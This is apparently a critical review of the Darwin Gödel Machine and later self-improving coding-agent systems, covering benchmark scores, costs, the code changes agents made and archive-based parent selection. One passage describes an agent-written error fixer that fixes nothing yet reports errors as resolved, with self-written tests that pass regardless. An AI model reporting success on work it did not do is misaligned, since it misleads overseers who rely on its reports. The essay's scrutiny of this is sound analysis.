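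Creating children in parallel saves time, but new results influence parent selection less often. All the parents in a round come from the archive as it stood at the start of the round, so an excellent new child can't be chosen as a parent until the next round. With four children per round, a Polyglot run can use new results to choose parents only 20 times, compared with 80 times if it made one child at a time.

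The researchers chose the testing models partly for convenience. SWE-bench is harder, so they used Claude, which had coded better in their preliminary tests. For Polyglot they switched to o3-mini, which gave faster iterations and avoided Claude's rate limits.

Every model ran at a temperature of 1.0, which leaves considerable randomness in its choice of words. The same parent can therefore respond to the same request with two different edits, and only one of the resulting children may work. The choice of parents is also random, so two runs with identical settings will almost certainly produce different trees.

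## How much did the agents improve, and at what cost?

In the DGM's main SWE-bench run, the base agent scored 20.0% and the best evolved agent scored 50.0%. On Polyglot, the score rose from 14.0% to 38.0% on the tasks used in the search, and from 14.2% to 30.7% on the full benchmark. Both agents in each comparison used the same frozen model, so the gains came from changes to the scaffold. How impressive the gains are depends on which tasks the agents attempted and how weak the base agent was.

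### The tasks behind the scores

| Benchmark | Tasks | Base agent | Best agent | Gain in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | up to 200 of 500 | 20.0% | 50.0% | 30.0 |
| Polyglot, search sample | 50 of 225 | 14.0% | 38.0% | 24.0 |
| Polyglot, full benchmark | 225 | 14.2% | 30.7% | 16.5 |

The SWE-bench row is marked "up to" because stronger agents attempted more tasks. Every working agent attempted 60. An agent that solved more than 40% of those and ranked among the top two in the archive then attempted another 140. The best agent's 50.0% therefore means 100 tasks out of 200. The base agent, at 20.0%, would normally have stopped at 60 tasks, which would make its score 12 out of 60. With samples of these sizes, chance could shift the 30-point gain by about 12 points in either direction, which is too little to explain the whole gain.

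The 200 tasks come from only three of SWE-bench's 12 projects. Django, a framework for building websites, supplies 153 of them, the documentation tool Sphinx 25, and the astronomy library Astropy 22. The tasks do not seem unusually easy, since OpenHands, a human-built agent, solved 51.0% of them and 53.0% of the full benchmark. But the search used tasks from the same set to score agents and diagnose their failures, and Zhang and colleagues report no score for the best agent on the benchmark's other 300 tasks.

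o1 had access to the hidden tests during diagnosis, so its diagnoses could have included hints about particular answers. Zhang and colleagues checked the logs and code changes by hand and found no sign of this.

Polyglot offers a cleaner check because most of its tasks played no part in the search. The base agent solved 32 of the 225 tasks and the best agent solved 69. If both repeated their earlier results on the 50 search tasks, the base agent solved 25 of the other 175 (14.3%) and the best agent solved 50 (28.6%), so the success rate on those tasks roughly doubled. This is a smaller gain than the rise from 14.0% to 38.0% on the search tasks, but it is better evidence of a general improvement.

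Zhang and colleagues ran the DGM three times on Polyglot, and the final scores averaged 40.7%, with a standard deviation of 2.3 percentage points. Each of the 50 tasks is worth two points, so these figures fit final scores of 38%, 42% and 42%, a spread of only two tasks. The process seems fairly repeatable on Polyglot, although luck in picking the best agent probably inflated all three scores. They report no second run on SWE-bench, so readers can't tell how much the final score would vary there.

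### Human-built agents

Zhang and colleagues compared their SWE-bench agent with OpenHands because, in April 2025, it was the highest-scoring open-source entry whose results the SWE-bench team had reproduced. OpenHands used the same model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet (New), and solved two more of the 200 tasks than the DGM's agent, so the two were effectively level. Some closed-source agents scored higher, and Zhang and colleagues leave open whether a longer run would have produced an agent that matched them.

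The Darwin Gödel Machine paper describes OpenHands as the product of painstaking human work, but a much simpler agent had come close to its score. By the end of 2024, Anthropic had reported 49% on all 500 tasks of SWE-bench Verified with the same model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet (New). Its agent had a short prompt and two tools, one for running shell commands and one for viewing and editing files. Each attempt continued until the model ended it or ran out of context, the amount of text it can take in at once. OpenHands used Anthropic's prompt unchanged and added a system message, according to *OpenHands CodeAct v2.1 v/s Tools + Claude 3.5 Sonnet* (2024).

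Like Anthropic's agent, the DGM's base agent had a shell tool and an editing tool, but it scored 29 points lower. One known difference was the editing tool. Anthropic tried several ways of specifying an edit and found that the most reliable was to replace a passage that occurred exactly once in the file. The base agent had no such command, though the DGM later added one with the same rule. Anthropic had also tested its tool descriptions on many kinds of tasks and rewritten them wherever the model might misunderstand. The agents may have differed in other ways too, so the editing tool may not explain the whole gap.

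Zhang and colleagues kept the base agent simple so that any self-improvement would be easy to see. This is a reasonable experimental design, but it means that much of the 30-point gain may have come from removing handicaps that a careful engineer would not have introduced. The DGM automatically reached roughly the performance that people had already obtained from the same model, but it did not find a clearly better scaffold.

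On Polyglot, the DGM's base agent scored below Aider, a human-built coding agent, and its best evolved agent scored far above it. Zhang and colleagues measured Aider on the same tasks, with one attempt at each. But Aider is a weaker baseline than it may appear. Zhang and colleagues say that people had developed and tested it against Polyglot for over a year, but the benchmark's announcement, which they also cite, dates from December 2024, only five months before the DGM was published. Aider's public leaderboard also reports pass@2, so its developer had less reason to optimize for the first attempt.

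### Transfer to other models and benchmarks

A scaffold that only suited one model or one set of tasks would have limited value. Zhang and colleagues therefore froze the best agents and retested them in new settings, without any further evolution:

| Evolved on | Tested on | Model in the test | Base agent | Evolved agent | Gain in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench | SWE-bench | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 19.0% | 59.5% | 40.5 |
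| SWE-bench | SWE-bench | o3-mini | 23.0% | 33.0% | 10.0 |
| Polyglot | Polyglot | Claude 3.5 Sonnet (New) | 32.0% | 33.3% | 1.3 |
| Polyglot | Polyglot | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 35.6% | 36.8% | 1.2 |
| SWE-bench | Polyglot | o3-mini (inferred) | 14.2% | 28.9% | 14.7 |
| Polyglot | SWE-bench | Claude 3.5 Sonnet (New) (inferred) | 20.0% | 24.5% | 4.5 |

The models in the last two rows are inferred from the base agent's scores, which match those in the main runs.

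The scaffold evolved on SWE-bench helped Claude 3.7 Sonnet even more than it had helped Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the model used in the search. The base agent scored 20.0% with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, 19.0% with Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 23.0% with o3-mini. With the evolved scaffold, the scores were 50.0%, 59.5% and 33.0%. The base scaffold seems to have limited performance so severely that changing the model made almost no difference. If so, the evolved scaffold removed that bottleneck even for a model not used in the search, but Claude 3.7 Sonnet's 40.5-point gain would overstate how much the same changes could add to a competent scaffold.

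The Polyglot results are much weaker. With either Claude model, the evolved agent solved only about three more of the 225 tasks than the base agent, a difference well within the range of chance, so the results show no clear benefit for Claude. Zhang and colleagues nevertheless conclude that these results also suggest improvements that generalize across models. Sakana AI calls the DGM's improvements "fundamental and broadly transferable" in its announcement, citing the SWE-bench model tests without mentioning the small gains on Polyglot.

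The model also mattered more than the scaffold on Polyglot. Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 32.0% with the unmodified base agent, slightly more than the 30.7% that o3-mini scored after the entire search. Switching to Claude would therefore have produced a higher score without the search, though Claude costs more to run.

Improvements transferred better from SWE-bench to Polyglot than the reverse. The agent evolved on SWE-bench scored 28.9% on Polyglot without having seen any of its tasks, a gain nearly 90% as large as the one the DGM made by evolving on Polyglot directly. The agent evolved on Polyglot gained only 4.5 points on SWE-bench, too little to rule out chance, possibly because Polyglot's mostly single-file tasks give an agent little reason to get better at navigating large projects. Skills learned on large projects may carry over more easily to small exercises.

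The 28.9% score is also some evidence against the idea that evolved scaffolds work well only with the model used in the search. If the inference about o3-mini is correct, this scaffold doubled the score even though both the model and the benchmark were new. o3-mini may have had a particular problem with the base agent on Polyglot that Claude didn't have and that either evolved scaffold could fix.

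Zhang and colleagues also ran a version of the DGM that used only the Python tasks in Polyglot. Its best agent did slightly better on Python than the agent evolved on all six languages, and somewhat worse on the others. It still clearly beat the base agent and Aider on the languages excluded from its evolution. This is good evidence that the changes were not specific to one programming language, although all the tasks came from the same collection of exercises.

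### Money and time

One DGM run on SWE-bench cost about $22,000 and took about two weeks. The run had 40 rounds of two children each, so a round took a little over eight hours on average. Each of the two main control runs, one without self-improvement and one without an archive, cost about $10,000.

Testing accounts for most of the cost. Zhang and colleagues estimate that testing one agent on 60 SWE-bench tasks with Claude 3.5 Sonnet costs $350, or nearly $6 per task. About 41 of the 80 children could edit code, and testing all of them on 60 tasks would cost roughly $14,000, almost two-thirds of the total. A child that failed the first ten-task check cost about $60 to test. The remaining money had to cover the diagnoses, the self-modifications and the extra 140-task tests, which cost about $800 each.

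The control runs were cheaper than the DGM's partly because fewer of their agents reached the expensive tests. Only about a third of their child agents could edit code, compared with half of the DGM's, and those that couldn't were dropped before those tests.

Testing an agent on 60 Polyglot tasks with o3-mini costs about $5, one-seventieth of the SWE-bench price. At that rate, testing 80 agents costs at most $400, not including the cost of Claude's edits. The lower cost may be why the paper includes three runs on Polyglot and only one on SWE-bench. Cost seems less likely to explain the lack of a final test on the rest of SWE-bench Verified. At the average cost per task, running the best agent on the other 300 tasks would have cost about $1,750, or 8% of the price of the search.

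The better agents also tend to cost more to use, on top of the cost of the search. Some of the evolved agents make several attempts at a task and ask a model to choose the best one, which multiplies the number of model calls. Zhang and colleagues note that cost and performance are only loosely related, and that some expensive agents did worse than cheaper ones. Still, the comparison between 20.0% and 50.0% does not hold spending per task constant. SICA, by contrast, included cost and time in the score it optimized.

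Zhang and colleagues defend the expense mainly by arguing that a method that keeps improving is preferable to a cheaper one that stalls. This is persuasive if the cheaper method has stalled, but the control run without self-improvement reached 39.0% for less than half the money, and the paper does not show what that run would have scored with another $12,000.

The DGM paper also compares the DGM's cost with the salaries of the expert engineers who built leading commercial agents. Nobody has published what that work cost, so the comparison is a guess. Anthropic's two-tool agent suggests that matching the DGM's score did not require an elaborate system, although the company says it put a lot of effort into the tool descriptions. The DGM also required human work, including designing the search and writing the detailed advice in the diagnosis prompt.

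Finally, they point out that language-model training was also expensive at first, and expect methods like the DGM to become cheaper as models improve and computing costs fall. A later experiment gives this prediction only limited support. *Mendel Gödel Machine* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes a successor to the DGM whose SWE-bench run took 96 hours on eight Nvidia H100 chips, or 769 chip-hours. At an assumed rental price of $3 per chip-hour, that is about $2,300, roughly a tenth of what the DGM run cost. But the search was also smaller, with 200 single-task tests and 24 attempts at self-modification, compared with nearly 3,000 tests and 80 attempts for the DGM. This explains at least as much of the lower cost as cheaper computing does. Liu and colleagues say that such experiments remain expensive, and that this limited how many independent runs they could report.

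### The scores in 2026

Liu and colleagues started their search with Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, an open-weight model released in April 2026. With an unevolved scaffold, it scored 68.3% on the same 60 SWE-bench tasks that the DGM used for its standard tests. That is higher than the 50.0% that the DGM had reached on its 200 tasks about a year earlier, after two weeks of search.

This makes 50.0% unremarkable as an absolute score, but it is not evidence against the DGM's method. The experiment measured how much a scaffold could improve while the model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, stayed fixed, and a better model does not change that result. Gains from better models and better scaffolds can also add up, since evolution raised the Qwen agent's score by a further 5 to 10 points, depending on the method.

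A higher starting score makes later gains harder to compare with the DGM's. An agent that starts at 68.3% can gain at most 31.7 points, and the faulty tasks in SWE-bench Verified probably make some of those unattainable. A 10-point gain from that level may be as difficult as a much larger gain from 20.0%. Newer models have also had more chance to memorize the published fixes, which could explain part of the difference between the 2025 and 2026 models.

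The agents' final scores are not a fair ranking of the search methods, because they come from a mixture of models and task samples. *Recursive Self-Improvement on a Budget* (2026) lists 53% for SICA, 50.0% for the DGM, 56.7% for the Huxley-Gödel Machine and 78.3% for the Mendel Gödel Machine. This last score is the highest at least partly because the search started from 68.3%.

How much a better scaffold can still add to a strong model is less clear. Epoch AI holds that performance on SWE-bench Verified depends as much on the scaffold as on the model's ability. But in its *SWE-bench Verified Technical Report*, Verdent, which sells a coding agent, describes removing all of its agent's advanced tools and leaving only basic ones for running commands and for reading, writing and editing files. With Claude Sonnet 4.5, the score changed very little.

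The two claims are compatible if most of the benefit comes from getting the basics right. Verdent's stripped-down agent still had a separate editing tool, whereas the DGM's base agent lacked a good one. On this view, a search can make large gains quickly when it starts from a poor scaffold, but much less improvement is available when the scaffold is already good.

However, Liu and colleagues' results show that a newer model does not guarantee a high starting score. The scaffold that scored 68.3% with Qwen scored only 50.0% with DeepSeek-V4-Flash and 45.0% with DeepSeek-V4-Pro, two other models from 2026. The comparison is uneven because Qwen could reason at length before acting, while the DeepSeek models ran with that mode off. Even so, both DeepSeek models did much better with the scaffolds that had evolved on Qwen, so a search could still greatly improve some combinations of model and scaffold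 in 2026.

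## What did the agents change in their own code?

Zhang and colleagues published the six code changes that led to their best SWE-bench agent and the four that led to their best Polyglot agent. Some repair a clumsy tool and add almost no computation to each task. Others use more computation on each task, for example by making three attempts instead of one. The distinction matters because an agent that makes several attempts will often solve more tasks, even if no single attempt is better than before.

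### The best SWE-bench agent

| Change | Weakness it addressed | Extra model use per task |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Check the patch and retry | The agent could submit an empty patch, or one that changed only tests | Up to two more attempts, but only after a bad patch |
| 2. View a range of lines | The editor showed whole files | None |
| 3. Replace one exact passage | The editor overwrote whole files | None |
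| 4. Summarize a long conversation | The attempt failed when the model ran out of context | A summary, then the rest of the attempt |
| 5. Produce several solutions and choose one | The agent submitted its first acceptable patch | Usually two more attempts, plus test runs |
| 6. Show earlier solutions to later attempts | Later attempts started with no knowledge of earlier ones | Longer prompts |

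The patch check is a short function that reads the names of the changed files. It rejects a patch that changes no files or only test files, since adding a test for `kernS` would not repair it. After a rejection, the agent restores the project to its original state and tries again, with a note in the prompt about what went wrong. It makes at most three attempts.

The function treats a file as a test if its path starts with `tests/` or `test_`, or ends with `_test.py`. This works for Django and Sphinx, which keep their tests in a top-level `tests` folder. SymPy and Astropy keep theirs in deeper folders, so the function would treat a file such as `sympy/core/tests/test_sympify.py` as ordinary source code. The 60 tasks that every working agent attempted all come from Django and Sphinx, so scores on those tasks could not reveal the error.

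The second change is the `view_range` option. The third replaces the old `edit` command with `str_replace`, which swaps one unique passage for another. If the passage is missing or occurs more than once, the command changes nothing and returns an error. For example, if the model tries to change one `return None` in a file that contains four, the error reports four matches, and the model has to include neighbouring lines to make the passage unique.

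Agent 24, the ancestor of many later agents, introduced `str_replace` and scored 40.5%. If Zhang and colleagues list the changes in the order the agents made them, agent 24 had only the first three. In that case, better editing tools and a cheap check on the patch would account for about two-thirds of the rise from 20.0% to 50.0%. The last three changes would account for the other 9.5 points, at a much higher cost per task.

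The fourth change handles conversations that are too long for the model's context. The agent keeps the last two messages, asks the model to summarize everything before them, and continues from the summary. According to its description, the function keeps tool results intact, but the code leaves out any older results that are not plain text. The summary may therefore omit what the agent's commands returned. The code also sets no limit on repeated summaries, so if the last two messages alone are too long, the agent could keep summarizing until its time runs out.

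The fifth change made the agent continue after its first valid patch. It used its three attempts to collect up to three valid patches, ran the project's existing tests on each, and gave a model the issue, the patches and the test reports so that it could choose one. The model's choice was final, so it could pick a patch that had failed more tests than another. The sixth change corrected this by selecting the patch with the best test score and using the model only to break ties.

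The sixth change also provides each new attempt with the earlier patches and their test reports. A later attempt can then fix a patch that almost worked, but it may also repeat a mistaken idea that a fresh attempt would have avoided.

These last changes use the model more than the number of attempts suggests, because the agent also prompts it to run the tests. A full run includes three attempts at the issue and three test runs, sometimes followed by a choice between tied patches. The agent then tests the winning patch again but only logs the score, so this last test run cannot affect the answer.

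### The best Polyglot agent

The Polyglot agent's first change also let it attempt each exercise up to three times. After each attempt, the agent ran the test commands for the exercise's programming language and put the results in the next prompt, stopping early if all the tests passed. It had no access to the benchmark's hidden tests, so it could run only tests already in the folder or written by the model.

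The second change let the editor view a range of lines, replace a unique passage, insert text at a line, and undo the last edit. Unlike agent 24, this agent kept the command for overwriting a whole file, which is useful when most tasks involve writing one file from scratch.

The third change made the `insert` command place text after the given line instead of before it. The editor still rejected line numbers below 1, so the command could no longer add text at the top of a file, where a new import would often go. The model could work around this with another command. This small fault might have little effect on a benchmark score, and the agent that contained it still became an ancestor of the best one.

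The fourth change improved how the agent reads test results. The original version counted a pass whenever the letters "ok" appeared in the output, so a line marked "not ok" counted as both a pass and a failure, and the word "broken" counted as a pass. The new version extracts the names of individual tests for Python, JavaScript and Rust, along with some error messages. For C++, Go and Java, it still counts words.

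A larger flaw remained. Each attempt starts with a clean copy of the exercise and a new conversation, and the prompt includes the earlier test results but not the earlier code. If the results got worse between attempts, the prompt even includes the advice "Consider reverting some changes", although the agent has already erased them. The SWE-bench agent avoids this problem by including the earlier patches in the prompt.

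The Polyglot agent still solved more than twice as many tasks as the base agent. Zhang and colleagues did not test the changes one at a time, so it is unclear how much of this gain came from the extra attempts and how much from the editor.

### Two versions of a finer editor

Agents 6 and 24 both tried to let the model edit part of a file. Agent 6 scored 23.3% and agent 24 scored 40.5%, and Zhang and colleagues use the pair to show how much the implementation can matter. They also print the suggestion each agent received, but the headings appear to be swapped, because each suggestion matches the other agent's code.

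Agent 6 kept the `edit` command and added two modes. In line mode, the model supplies a list of lines to insert, delete or replace, identified by number. In token mode, it supplies a piece of text and a replacement. This is close to what `str_replace` does, but the two editors respond very differently when something goes wrong:

| Situation | Agent 6, token mode | Agent 24 |
|---|---|---|
| The text occurs once | Replaces it | Replaces it |
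| The text occurs several times | Replaces every occurrence | Changes nothing and reports the number of matches |
| The text does not occur | Changes nothing but reports success | Changes nothing and reports an error |

The last case is probably the most harmful, because a model that slightly misquotes a line gets a message that the edit succeeded and may submit its work without fixing the bug.

Agent 6 also added a safeguard that blocks some correct edits. It compares the first three lines of the file before and after the edit, and cancels the edit if they are less than 70% similar. It does the same for the last three lines. Suppose a file begins with these lines:

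```
import os
import re
import sys
```

If the model inserts `import abc` at the top of the file, the first three lines become `import abc`, `import os` and `import re`. The editor scores the old and new openings as only 63% similar, so it cancels the edit. Adding an import is one of the most common edits in Python. Agent 6 added ten tests for its new editor, but none inserts a line at the top of a file.

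These faults help explain agent 6's low score, but the 17-point gap does not isolate their effect. Agent 24's parent could already view a range of lines, unlike agent 6's parent. The scores also appear to come from different numbers of tasks, since 23.3% matches 14 out of 60 and 40.5% matches 81 out of 200. The code is better evidence than the scores that agent 24's version of the idea was sound and agent 6's was not.

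### How new were these changes?

People had already built most of these features into coding agents. Anthropic's two-tool agent from 2024 followed the same rule for replacing a passage, and its editor had five commands: `view`, `create`, `str_replace`, `insert` and `undo_edit`. The best Polyglot agent ended up with the same five, plus the old `edit` command. The names of the inputs also match, including `view_range`, `old_str` and `insert_line`. Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote these changes, and this interface was very likely in its training data, which is a more plausible explanation than independent invention.

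Earlier systems had also chosen between several patches. Agentless, a human-designed system from 2024, generated many candidate patches, filtered them with the project's existing tests and chose one by majority vote. In the same year, Aider's developer ran it repeatedly on SWE-bench tasks until it produced a plausible edit. The DGM's rule against patches that change only tests is more specific and may have been original, but it is a small addition to an established practice.

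The base agent's main file already imported `score_tie_breaker`, a function the fifth change uses to choose between patches. Wang and colleagues, who reused the DGM's starting agents, describe two more functions in the SWE-bench version, one that summarizes a project's tests and one that runs them and writes a report. The base agent's main function used none of these, so much of the fifth change connected code the DGM researchers had already written.

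The search did useful work that engineers spend a lot of time on: it identified weaknesses in a particular agent, turned known remedies into working code, and kept a combination that raised the score. But the changes are weak evidence that such a search can discover designs people haven't already tried, especially since a frozen model generates every change and will tend to repeat ideas from its training data.

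### Changes in later systems

Wang and colleagues inspected the code of agents from their system, the Huxley-Gödel Machine, and highlighted one that performs several self-modifications in response to a single instruction. The agent runs tests after each attempt and revises its work if they fail. When the task is to modify the agent itself, each revision is another self-modification.

Wang and colleagues suggest that the agent can be seen as "self-motivated", because nobody told it to modify itself repeatedly. A simpler explanation is that the agent uses the same procedure for benchmark tasks and for its own code, so a retry loop that helps with benchmark tasks will also run when the agent modifies itself. The DGM's agents likewise use one main function for both.

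The printed patch also adds an automatic error fixer, but it doesn't fix any errors. If a Python module is missing, the fixer only records a message that it "Would attempt to install" the module. According to a comment in the code, it skips the installation to avoid side effects. It handles syntax errors and failed tests the same way. It then returns a value indicating that the errors were resolved, and the agent logs the message.

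The agent's own tests did not expose this. One supplies a function definition with a missing colon but checks only that the words "Fixed syntax" appear in the result, so a comment containing those words would pass. All 29 tests in the agent's project passed, so even many passing tests are poor evidence that a self-modification works if the same agent wrote both the tests and the modification.

Some agents also saved records of their changes inside their own source folders. When a later agent changed such a record, the new patch contained another patch. One 727-line file held test output and code from an earlier attempt. Wang and colleagues think these records could help agents plan further ahead, because they show how one modification affects the next. The records could equally take up the model's context without helping, and no experiment compares agents with and without them.

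Liu and colleagues attribute the gains of their Mendel Gödel Machine to reusable workflow improvements. Its scaffold raised Qwen3.6-35B-A3B's score on Polyglot from 50.8% to 93.3%, and the same scaffold scored 96.9% when moved to DeepSeek-V4-Pro. Such improvements may transfer well because many models benefit from checking their work or learning from a failed attempt. In later systems, called hyperagents, agents also added memory and tracked their own performance.

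### Tools that last for one task

An agent can also write new tools while it works on a task, without any search beforehand. In *Live-SWE-agent*, Xia, Wang and colleagues (2025) started with mini-SWE-agent, a human-written agent of about 100 lines that can only run shell commands. They added tool-writing instructions to the prompt and a short message after every step to make the model consider whether a new tool would help. Each tool is a script that the model saves and runs from the shell.

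One of these scripts was an editor that replaces, inserts or deletes text and prints a warning if it can't find the passage to replace. The usual shell command for this job, `sed`, reports success without a warning in that case, which is the same fault that agent 6 built into its editor.

The model wrote another script to display MARC files, a format for library records, in readable form. The test cases for the issue it was working on were MARC files, some of them binary. The DGM's diagnosis prompt rules out such a tool, because it requires improvements to be useful for any project. Every descendant of a DGM agent inherits its features, so a specialized tool would clutter all later tasks. In Xia and colleagues' system, each new task starts from the same simple agent, so they tell the model that its tools do not need to be general.

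They tested the method on all 500 tasks in SWE-bench Verified, with one attempt per task:

| Model | Score without new tools | Score with new tools | Average cost per task |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 mini | 59.8% | 63.0% | $0.04 → $0.05 |
| GPT-5 | 65.0% | 68.4% | $0.28 → $0.27 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 70.6% | 75.4% | $0.56 → $0.68 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 74.2% | 77.4% | $0.46 → $0.48 |

Each gain is small enough that luck could explain much of it, but all four models improved. The cost fell with GPT-5 and rose only slightly with the others, perhaps because one script can replace several commands.

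Xia and colleagues report that their agent solved 65.0% of the 60 standard SWE-bench tasks, compared with 53.3% for the DGM. The DGM's score comes from Wang and colleagues' later run with GPT-5 and GPT-5 mini, not from the original experiment. The difference is seven tasks, and much of it may come from how well people had designed mini-SWE-agent, the simple agent that Xia and colleagues started with. With GPT-5 mini, it solved 59.8% of the full benchmark before it wrote any tools, whereas the DGM's starting agent scored 40% in Wang and colleagues' run.

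The difference in cost is much clearer. Live-SWE-agent needs no search, while the original DGM run cost about $22,000. With Claude Sonnet 4.5, writing its own tools added 12 cents to Live-SWE-agent's average task, so it would take more than 180,000 tasks for the extra expense to reach $22,000. This comparison still favours the DGM, because it leaves out the cost of running the scaffold the DGM produced, and the DGM's best SWE-bench agent usually makes three attempts at every task.

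Live-SWE-agent does not carry tools over from one task to the next, so it may write much the same editor hundreds of times. It also does not get better at writing tools, because its instructions and model stay the same. The DGM's agents, by contrast, pass their tools on to their descendants.

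## Does an archive beat always building on the best agent?

An agent's improvements are passed on only if the search later chooses that agent as a parent. Greedy selection always builds on the best agent so far. The DGM chooses parents from across its archive, which Zhang and colleagues argue finds better agents in the long run. In their experiments, the DGM outscored a greedy version of itself by 10.3 points on SWE-bench and 8 points on Polyglot. However, they report only one greedy score for each benchmark, and some later searches without an archive have come close to the DGM's results.

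### Deceptive landscapes

Researchers often picture a search as a walk across a landscape, where each possible agent is a point, its score is the height of the ground, and a self-modification is a step to a nearby point. Greedy selection always continues from the highest point found so far, which works well if a series of upward steps leads to the best agents. On a deceptive landscape, the route to the best agents first passes through lower-scoring ones, so a greedy search gets stuck on a lower peak.

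The last two changes in the DGM's best SWE-bench agent show how an agent's score could dip. After the fifth change, a model chose between several patches and could overrule the test results. If the model had often chosen badly, the score would have fallen, and a greedy run would have returned to the previous version. But the sixth change, which based the choice on test results, relied on the existing code for writing several patches.

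The idea that a search should keep such intermediate designs is much older than coding agents. Joel Lehman and Kenneth Stanley developed a method called novelty search, described in *Novelty Search and the Problem with Objectives* (2011). One of their test problems was a maze with dead ends close to the exit. A search that favoured simulated robots finishing near the exit kept producing robots that drove into those dead ends. Novelty search ignored the distance to the exit and favoured robots that finished somewhere earlier robots had not, and it found the way out far more reliably.

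Quality-diversity methods select for both score and variety. In the best-known one, MAP-Elites, researchers choose a few features of a design, such as a robot's height and weight, and divide the possible designs into a grid based on those features. The search keeps the highest-scoring design in each cell, so a light robot competes only with other light robots. Jeff Clune, one of the DGM's senior authors, co-wrote the papers on MAP-Elites and on Go-Explore, the method that inspired the DGM's parent selection.

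Stanley and Lehman made the general case in their book *Why Greatness Cannot Be Planned* (2015), which popularized the term "stepping stones". One of their examples comes from Picbreeder, a website where visitors bred pictures by repeatedly choosing the ones they liked. A picture of a car descended from one that looked like an alien's face. Someone who set out to breed a car and kept only the most car-like pictures would have discarded the alien face.

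This history supports the DGM's approach only indirectly. The DGM does not measure how agents differ, so its archive may fill up with near-copies. Simulating a robot in a maze also takes little compute, so a search can try many thousands of robots. The DGM produced only 80 children per run, so each attempt it used on a weak agent left one fewer for the best agent.

Building on weaker agents can slow progress. Suppose, for illustration, that every agent has a 10% chance of producing a child that scores three points more than its parent. A greedy run of 80 children can expect about eight successive improvements, or 24 points. If an archive-based run gives half its attempts to weaker agents, its leading line can expect only about four improvements, and much of the other work just helps weaker agents catch up. But if no single edit can improve the best agent, the greedy run gains nothing more,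 and only the archive-based run can still progress, by building on other agents. The value of an archive therefore depends on how often building on the best agent leads to a dead end, which only experiments can establish.

### Dips in the best agent's lineage

In the DGM's SWE-bench run, the lineage of the best agent includes two agents that scored lower than their parents, at iterations 4 and 56. A run that always built on the best agent would have skipped both. Zhang and colleagues take this as a sign that the archive let the search reach strong agents by building on weak ones.

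The dips show that the DGM built on lower-scoring agents, as its archive allows, but not that it needed to. A greedy run would have spent those attempts on the parent instead, and might have found the same improvement or a better one. The dips may also be noise. On 60 tasks, chance alone typically moves an agent's score by five or six points, so an agent that scored slightly below its parent may have been just as good.

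If the dips were only noise, the archive may still have helped, because noise can mislead a greedy search. Suppose an agent that solves 30% of tasks on average gets lucky on a test and solves 23 of 60 (38.3%). It would score at least that high about one time in ten. Suppose it then produces a better child, which solves 35% on average. The child must solve at least 24 of the 60 tasks to replace its parent, and the chance of that is only about one in four. Otherwise, a greedy run abandons a real improvement for good. In the DGM, if the child scored its average of 35%, it would have a selection weight of 0.18, compared with 0.12 for its parent.

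That is a good reason not to trust a single test result, but it is a different argument from the one about stepping stones. A greedy search could retest its best few agents and still build only on the one that scores highest.

Their other example is agent 24, which introduced `str_replace` and has many descendants. It is a poor example of a stepping stone, if that means a modest agent with better descendants. Its 40.5% score appears to be out of 200 tasks, and an agent normally attempted that many only if it ranked in the archive's top two. Agent 24 was therefore probably in the top two when it appeared, and a greedy run might well have built on it too.

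### Four versions of the search

To test the parts of their method, Zhang and colleagues also ran three altered versions of the DGM, known as ablations:

| Version | Which agent is the next parent? | Who edits the code? | SWE-bench | Polyglot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full DGM | Any agent in the archive, by weight | The parent | 50.0% | 38.0% |
| Greedy selection | The best agent so far | The parent | 39.7% | 30.0% |
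| Fixed modifier | Any agent in the archive, by weight | The base agent | 39.0% | 28.0% |
| Latest only | The most recent working agent | The parent | 23.0% | 14.0% |

The paper's main text uses the latest-only version as a baseline to show the value of open-ended exploration. That version gained only three points on SWE-bench and none on Polyglot. It is a weak baseline because it doesn't use scores to choose parents. A new child replaces its parent as long as it can still edit code, even if it solves half as many tasks. All later agents then descend from that child, and the search can't return to an earlier agent.

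The latest-only version doesn't test the argument about deceptive landscapes, because it builds on each new agent even when that agent scores lower than its parent. In the invented archive from the first section, greedy selection got stuck at B, which scored 28%. A latest-only run could have gone from A to B, then to the weaker C, and then to E, the best agent. The problem with the latest-only version is that it builds on harmful changes as readily as promising ones.

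Greedy selection is the most relevant comparison because it differs from the full DGM mainly in how it chooses a parent. It outscored the latest-only version by 16.7 points on SWE-bench and 16 points on Polyglot. The full DGM scored another 10.3 and 8 points higher. On these figures, about two-thirds of the DGM's advantage over the latest-only version comes from preferring the best agent, which does not require building on weaker ones.

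Zhang and colleagues say the greedy version replicates SICA's approach in their setting. It copies SICA's rule for choosing a parent but not SICA's more elaborate starting agent, so its result does not show how SICA itself would have performed.

The fixed-modifier version keeps the archive and the DGM's parent selection but removes self-improvement, because the base agent makes every edit. Its scores are within two points of the greedy version's on both benchmarks. Taken at face value, these results suggest that removing the wider choice of parents lowered scores about as much as removing self-improvement did.

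The archive may also have helped the search produce more working agents. In the full DGM's SWE-bench run, 51.3% of children could still edit code, compared with 32.5% in each of the latest-only and fixed-modifier runs. If each run made 80 children, that is 41 working agents against 26, a difference of about two and a half standard errors. This calculation assumes the children are independent, but they are not, because one badly damaged parent can have many broken children.

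The archive alone cannot explain the DGM's higher share of working children, because the fixed-modifier run also had an archive. The higher share appeared only when the search combined an archive with agents that edited their own code. The paper gives no figure for the greedy run, which would have been the most useful comparison. A greedy parent has usually done well on coding tasks, so its children might have worked about as often as the DGM's.

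### Could the greedy gap be luck?

The DGM scored 50.0% on SWE-bench and the greedy version 39.7%. If both agents attempted n tasks, the standard error of the gap, which is roughly how far chance typically moves it, is:

√(0.500 × 0.500 / n + 0.397 × 0.603 / n)

This formula treats the two sets of results as independent. On Polyglot, the same calculation uses 38.0%, 30.0% and 50 tasks.

| Comparison | Gap in points | Standard error in points | Gap divided by error |
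|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench, if both attempted 60 tasks | 10.3 | 9.0 | 1.1 |
| SWE-bench, if both attempted 200 tasks | 10.3 | 4.9 | 2.1 |
| Polyglot, 50 tasks | 8.0 | 9.4 | 0.8 |

Two equally good agents would differ by two standard errors or more about one time in twenty. With 200 tasks, the SWE-bench gap just passes this common threshold, but with 60 it falls well short. The Polyglot gap of four tasks, 19 against 15, also falls well short.

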